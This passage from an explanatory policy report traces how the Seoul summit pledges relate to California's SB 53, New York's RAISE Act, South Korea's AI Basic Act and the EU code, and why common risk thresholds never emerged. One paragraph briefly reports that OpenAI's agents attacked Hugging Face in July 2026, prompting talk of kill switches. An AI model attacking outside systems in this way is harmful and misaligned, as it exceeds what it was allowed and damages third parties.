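One provision could bring later international work into Californian practice. A company must describe in its framework how it has incorporated "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" (Governor of California, 2025). If the testing guidance from the institutes' Network became an international standard, developers would have to explain how they had incorporated it.

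### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, a week after President Trump issued an order intended to override state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had agreed with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and she signed the amendments in March 2026.

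New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They also removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was the closest New York came to the promise companies made in Seoul not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

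New York is still building its staff to enforce the RAISE Act. Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire for the state's AI oversight office in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

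The Seoul pledge was at most a distant influence on this law. The wording is similar and the dates fit, but the amendments had a much closer model in California. Illinois has since passed SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with frontier AI laws. The Illinois law goes further than the Seoul pledge in one respect by making outside evaluation compulsory.

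### South Korea and the use of summit texts

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after it hosted the summit. The act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of the largest models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, prepare for incidents and report to the science ministry, but they do not have to publish a framework. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

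A committee of South Korea's National Assembly approved an earlier version of the country's AI act in February 2023, nine months before the Bletchley summit, so the summits did not start the legislation. Hosting the Seoul summit may have made legislators more willing to finish it. The summits' influence on the country's AI safety institute is clearer. Leaders in Seoul agreed to work towards a network of such institutes, South Korea opened its own in November 2024, and the act then gave it a legal basis.

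The Network is also the best example of governments citing a summit text when they changed their conduct. Its founding statement presented it as building on the Seoul Statement of Intent, and its members have since tested models together for the first time. There is no comparable example of a national government citing a summit declaration as its reason for putting new duties on companies. California's advisers come closest, but they wrote for a US state.

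| Law or code | Duty to have a framework | In force | Maximum penalty | Enforcement by early December 2026 | Best evidence of a link to the summits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Adopt one, give it to the AI Office, publish a summary where needed | Rules since August 2025 | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | Powers since August 2026; existing models from 2027 | Shared drafters |
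| California SB 53 | Write, publish and follow one | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No public case | Advisers cited the Seoul pledge and the international scientific report |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow one | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | Registration open | Similar wording, mostly through California |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | None to publish; manage risks and report to the ministry | January 2026 | 30 million won | Grace period for fines | Timing; legal basis for the institute |

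### What else could explain the laws?

SB 53 includes a finding, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, that major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. Legislators may therefore have simply required what the industry was already doing, rather than following the Seoul summit pledge. But the pledge probably increased the number of companies California could cite as evidence that the practice was established, since only three had published a framework before the summit and several others did so around its February 2025 deadline.

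Domestic politics explains the timing of California's law better than the summits do. After the veto, Wiener needed a lighter bill that Newsom would sign. According to the California State Assembly, three campaign groups sponsored it, Anthropic and labour organisations supported it, and the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom, when he signed, also stressed the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, which was a reason to act regardless of the summits.

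The best-known security incidents happened after SB 53 and the first RAISE Act, so they cannot explain either. Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in April 2026, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. These incidents do help to explain later developments. In September Hochul said New York might require a "kill switch", an idea that CSIS says had lost support after the Californian veto. In December Californian legislators introduced bills on self-improving AI and independent oversight, and a lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) cited the Hugging Face attack as one reason for public concern.

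American federal policy was another source. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued two days before the Bletchley summit, introduced a threshold based on the computation used to train a model. State laws still use the threshold, although Trump revoked the order. CSIS considers the order the first internationally influential document on frontier AI, ahead of any European law or summit declaration.

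CSIS calls the process "coevolution". The same few companies, academics and campaigners took part in several drafting efforts between 2023 and 2025, so similar rules emerged in several places at once. Bengio supported SB 1047 before he worked on the European code. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, was vice-chair of the code's working group on transparency. CSIS notes that few people from developing countries took part in these efforts. Agreement among California, New York and Brussels may therefore reflect the views of a small circle more than a worldwide norm.

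A three-stage account fits the dates better than any single origin. In this account, a few companies created safety frameworks, the Seoul pledge led more companies to publish their own, and legislators then made the practice compulsory for their own reasons.

### The thresholds that never came

Governments made much less progress in deciding when a risk is intolerable. The UK government presented the Seoul ministers' plan for common thresholds as the first agreement of its kind between countries.

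Some preparatory work followed in 2024, when the OECD held a public consultation on risk thresholds and, in November, the Network issued a joint statement on risk assessment. The statement described qualities of a good assessment, such as transparency and reproducibility, but did not specify a level of risk at which a developer should stop. The Paris statement then left the subject out, and no government has published an explanation.

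France chose other priorities, which explains the missed deadline but not why nobody took up the work later. The change of US government three weeks before the Paris summit probably mattered more. The new administration was suspicious of regulation and international rules, and a common threshold would mean little without the US, where most of the leading developers are based.

Measurement was also an obstacle. Many countries have adopted the International Commission on Radiological Protection's recommended limit of one millisievert a year for the public's exposure to radiation from regulated sources, though the commission has no power over them. These countries can all measure a dose in the same unit, but there is no such unit for the help a model gives to somebody building a weapon. Anthropic found it hard to tell whether its own models had crossed the thresholds it had set.

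Governments would have found thresholds awkward even with better tests. A government can welcome a framework without knowing what it will have to do, but if it accepts a common threshold, it may one day have to tell its most successful AI company not to release a product while a foreign rival catches up. Ministers in Seoul avoided that commitment by agreeing only to work on proposals, and they did not assign any organisation to complete them.

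The laws passed since then do contain thresholds, but for other purposes:

- The amount of computation used in training determines which models the rules cover. The EU's strictest duties start at 10²⁵ operations, and the Californian and New York laws start at 10²⁶, ten times as much.
- SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by its result, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
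- Companies set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, both under SB 53 and under the EU code.
- The American order of June 2026 uses a classified test of cyber skills to choose which models the government asks to examine early, as the Federation of American Scientists explains.

Even the number of models covered is uncertain, because companies often keep their training figures secret. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that three models were above the American threshold and around fifteen more were between the European and American thresholds. Brookings wrote that no current model met the American threshold, but estimated that the Californian law covered five to eight companies.

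None of these numbers determines when a developer must hold back a model. The EU code comes closest, because a company that signs it must define what risk it considers acceptable and stop if a model fails that test. The AI Office can question the company's reasoning, but two companies can still choose different limits. Governments also have not agreed on which dangers a common threshold should cover. The EU includes large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, while the American state laws do not.

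### Did the summits only record what powerful actors wanted?

The most sceptical view is that summit commitments recorded what leading companies and governments already intended to do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before Seoul, so promising one required little change from them. Legislators then passed the parts that industry could accept and dropped the rest, including California's kill switch and New York's ban on risky releases. The American laws mostly bind large companies that had already published a framework. Several signatories that had not published one, such as MiniMax and Zhipu, probably earn too little for the laws to apply to them.

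The history of the thresholds supports this view more strongly. They would have required governments and companies to accept limits they had not already chosen, and nothing came of them. If summit texts had much force of their own, the ministers' plan should have affected what France or the United States did next.

The summits still made some difference. Companies that had no framework before Seoul published one afterwards, and at least some of them probably did so because of the deadline. The scientific report gave California's advisers an account of the evidence that experts nominated by 30 countries had helped to review, so they did not have to assemble one themselves or depend on the companies for it. Legislators also had a list of what a framework should contain, though much of it came from the companies' own policies.

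Defenders of the summits argue that they give later lawmakers wording and institutions to build on. The frameworks only partly support the claim about wording, because SB 1047 used its own. They support the claim about institutions more strongly, because the scientific report and METR's comparisons of frameworks continued after the summit ended. On thresholds, ministers described the dangers clearly enough for a later legislator to use, but no institution was responsible for turning that description into a number.

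The sceptical view also overlooks that a law still binds companies when their intentions change, even if it only required what they were already doing. In 2023 Anthropic meant to keep its promise to pause, but it gave up the promise in 2026. By contrast, a company subject to SB 53 can no longer simply stop publishing its framework.

That protection may not last. A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would create a federal framework and, for three years, override state laws on the development of AI models, Newsweek reports. CSIS notes that lawmakers drafting a possible federal bill are drawing on the state laws, so the duty to publish a framework could survive in a national law. If it did not, EU rules would still require companies to publish a summary, but American developers could again choose whether to publish the whole document, as they could when they signed the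 pledge in Seoul.
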